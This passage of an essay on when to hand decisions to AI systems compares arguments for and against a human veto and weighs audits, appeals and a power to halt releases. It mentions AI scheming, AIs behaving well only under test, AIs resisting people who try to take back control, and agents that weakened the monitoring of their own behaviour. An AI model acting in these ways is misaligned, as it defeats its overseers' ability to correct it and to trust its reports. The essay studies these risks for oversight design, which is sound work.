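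The essay's main conditions are that the AIs aren't *scheming* (pretending to share people's goals while pursuing others) and that they do good work even on tasks where nobody can check the result. Their capability and judgment should match those of top human experts in safety research. Developers would have to establish this through tests, after ruling out anything that could make the tests misleading, such as an AI that behaves well only because it recognises a test. The AIs should also remain open to correction by some group of people, and humans should keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed. Until these conditions are met, people can hand over some tasks and keep others.

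Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more optimistic. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published by the research group Forethought, argues that AIs could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than human decision-makers. It sets six conditions for handing off to them. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and they should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, and tested on lower-stakes work such as running a company.

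The essay also argues against keeping a human veto. If the AI makes better decisions, it will usually be right when the two disagree. Giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. People would also be most likely to veto the moral advice they most needed, for example about the suffering of wild animals.

The chess argument is sound when wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back do about the same harm. In that case, if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the earlier formula implies that a veto should stand only if its likelihood ratio is above 99, and few human objections are that reliable. But if wrongly going ahead does 100 times as much harm, a veto should stand if it carries any real information. Many of the decisions in question would be hard to reverse, so the harms could well be that unequal. The reviewer would still need some information, because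 a veto used at random only causes delay.

Chess also has a fixed definition of winning, and the two essays disagree most about decisions that lack one. Redwood Research would leave decisions about long-run values to people, while Bentham's Bulldog thinks these are among the most important to hand over to AIs. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, a human moral verdict is a prediction about those facts, and a better predictor could make it redundant. If there are no such facts, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs pursue a compromise among the values that people would hold after careful reflection. The AIs would then be predicting human preferences again, which raises the DeepMind researchers' question of how anyone would know that the prediction was correct. Nobody can observe what humanity would conclude after ideal reflection, so this prediction is much harder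 to test than one about a finance director.

To address the worry about mistakes, Bentham's Bulldog proposes making an early handoff reversible through a legal process for people to take back control. That would help, but people who have stopped making decisions may no longer be able to tell when to take control back, and a misaligned AI might not let them. The case for handing over a limited task, such as routine code releases, is much stronger because a company can count the outcomes and reverse the decision a month later.

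### Audits, appeals and the power to halt

Auditing a random sample of changes is a better way to find out whether the AI is reliable than briefly reviewing every change for approval. Approving 1,000 changes at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. In the same time, an engineer could spend an hour on each of 33 randomly chosen changes, running them and questioning the people who know the systems involved. If none of the 33 is defective, the overall defect rate is probably below 9%. After a year of such audits without a defect, the rate would probably be below 1%. Two-minute approvals give no comparable assurance, because many defects take longer than that to find.

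An appeal brings in private evidence from the person most likely to have it. OQ wanted SCHUFA to erase allegedly incorrect data. A bank clerk looking at the same score could hardly have known that anything was wrong with it. But people can contest a decision only if they know about it and receive a useful explanation, and they contest only the errors that hurt them. Someone granted a loan they can't repay is unlikely to appeal at the time, so an organisation that learned only from appeals would gradually become too lenient.

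The *power to halt* suits failures that affect many cases at once. In the insurance example, 300 extra defects in a month are easier to see in the outage rate than in any single change. One person who watches that rate and can stop all releases may protect the company better than ten engineers who approve changes one at a time. The AI must not be able to alter the monitoring or the switch that stops releases, because OpenAI's agents have already weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour.

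Audits and appeals come after the decision, which is too late when the harm is immediate and permanent. If an AI proposes to delete a customer's only backup, it should wait for the customer to approve, because nobody can restore the backup afterwards and the customer may be the only one who knows whether it is still needed.
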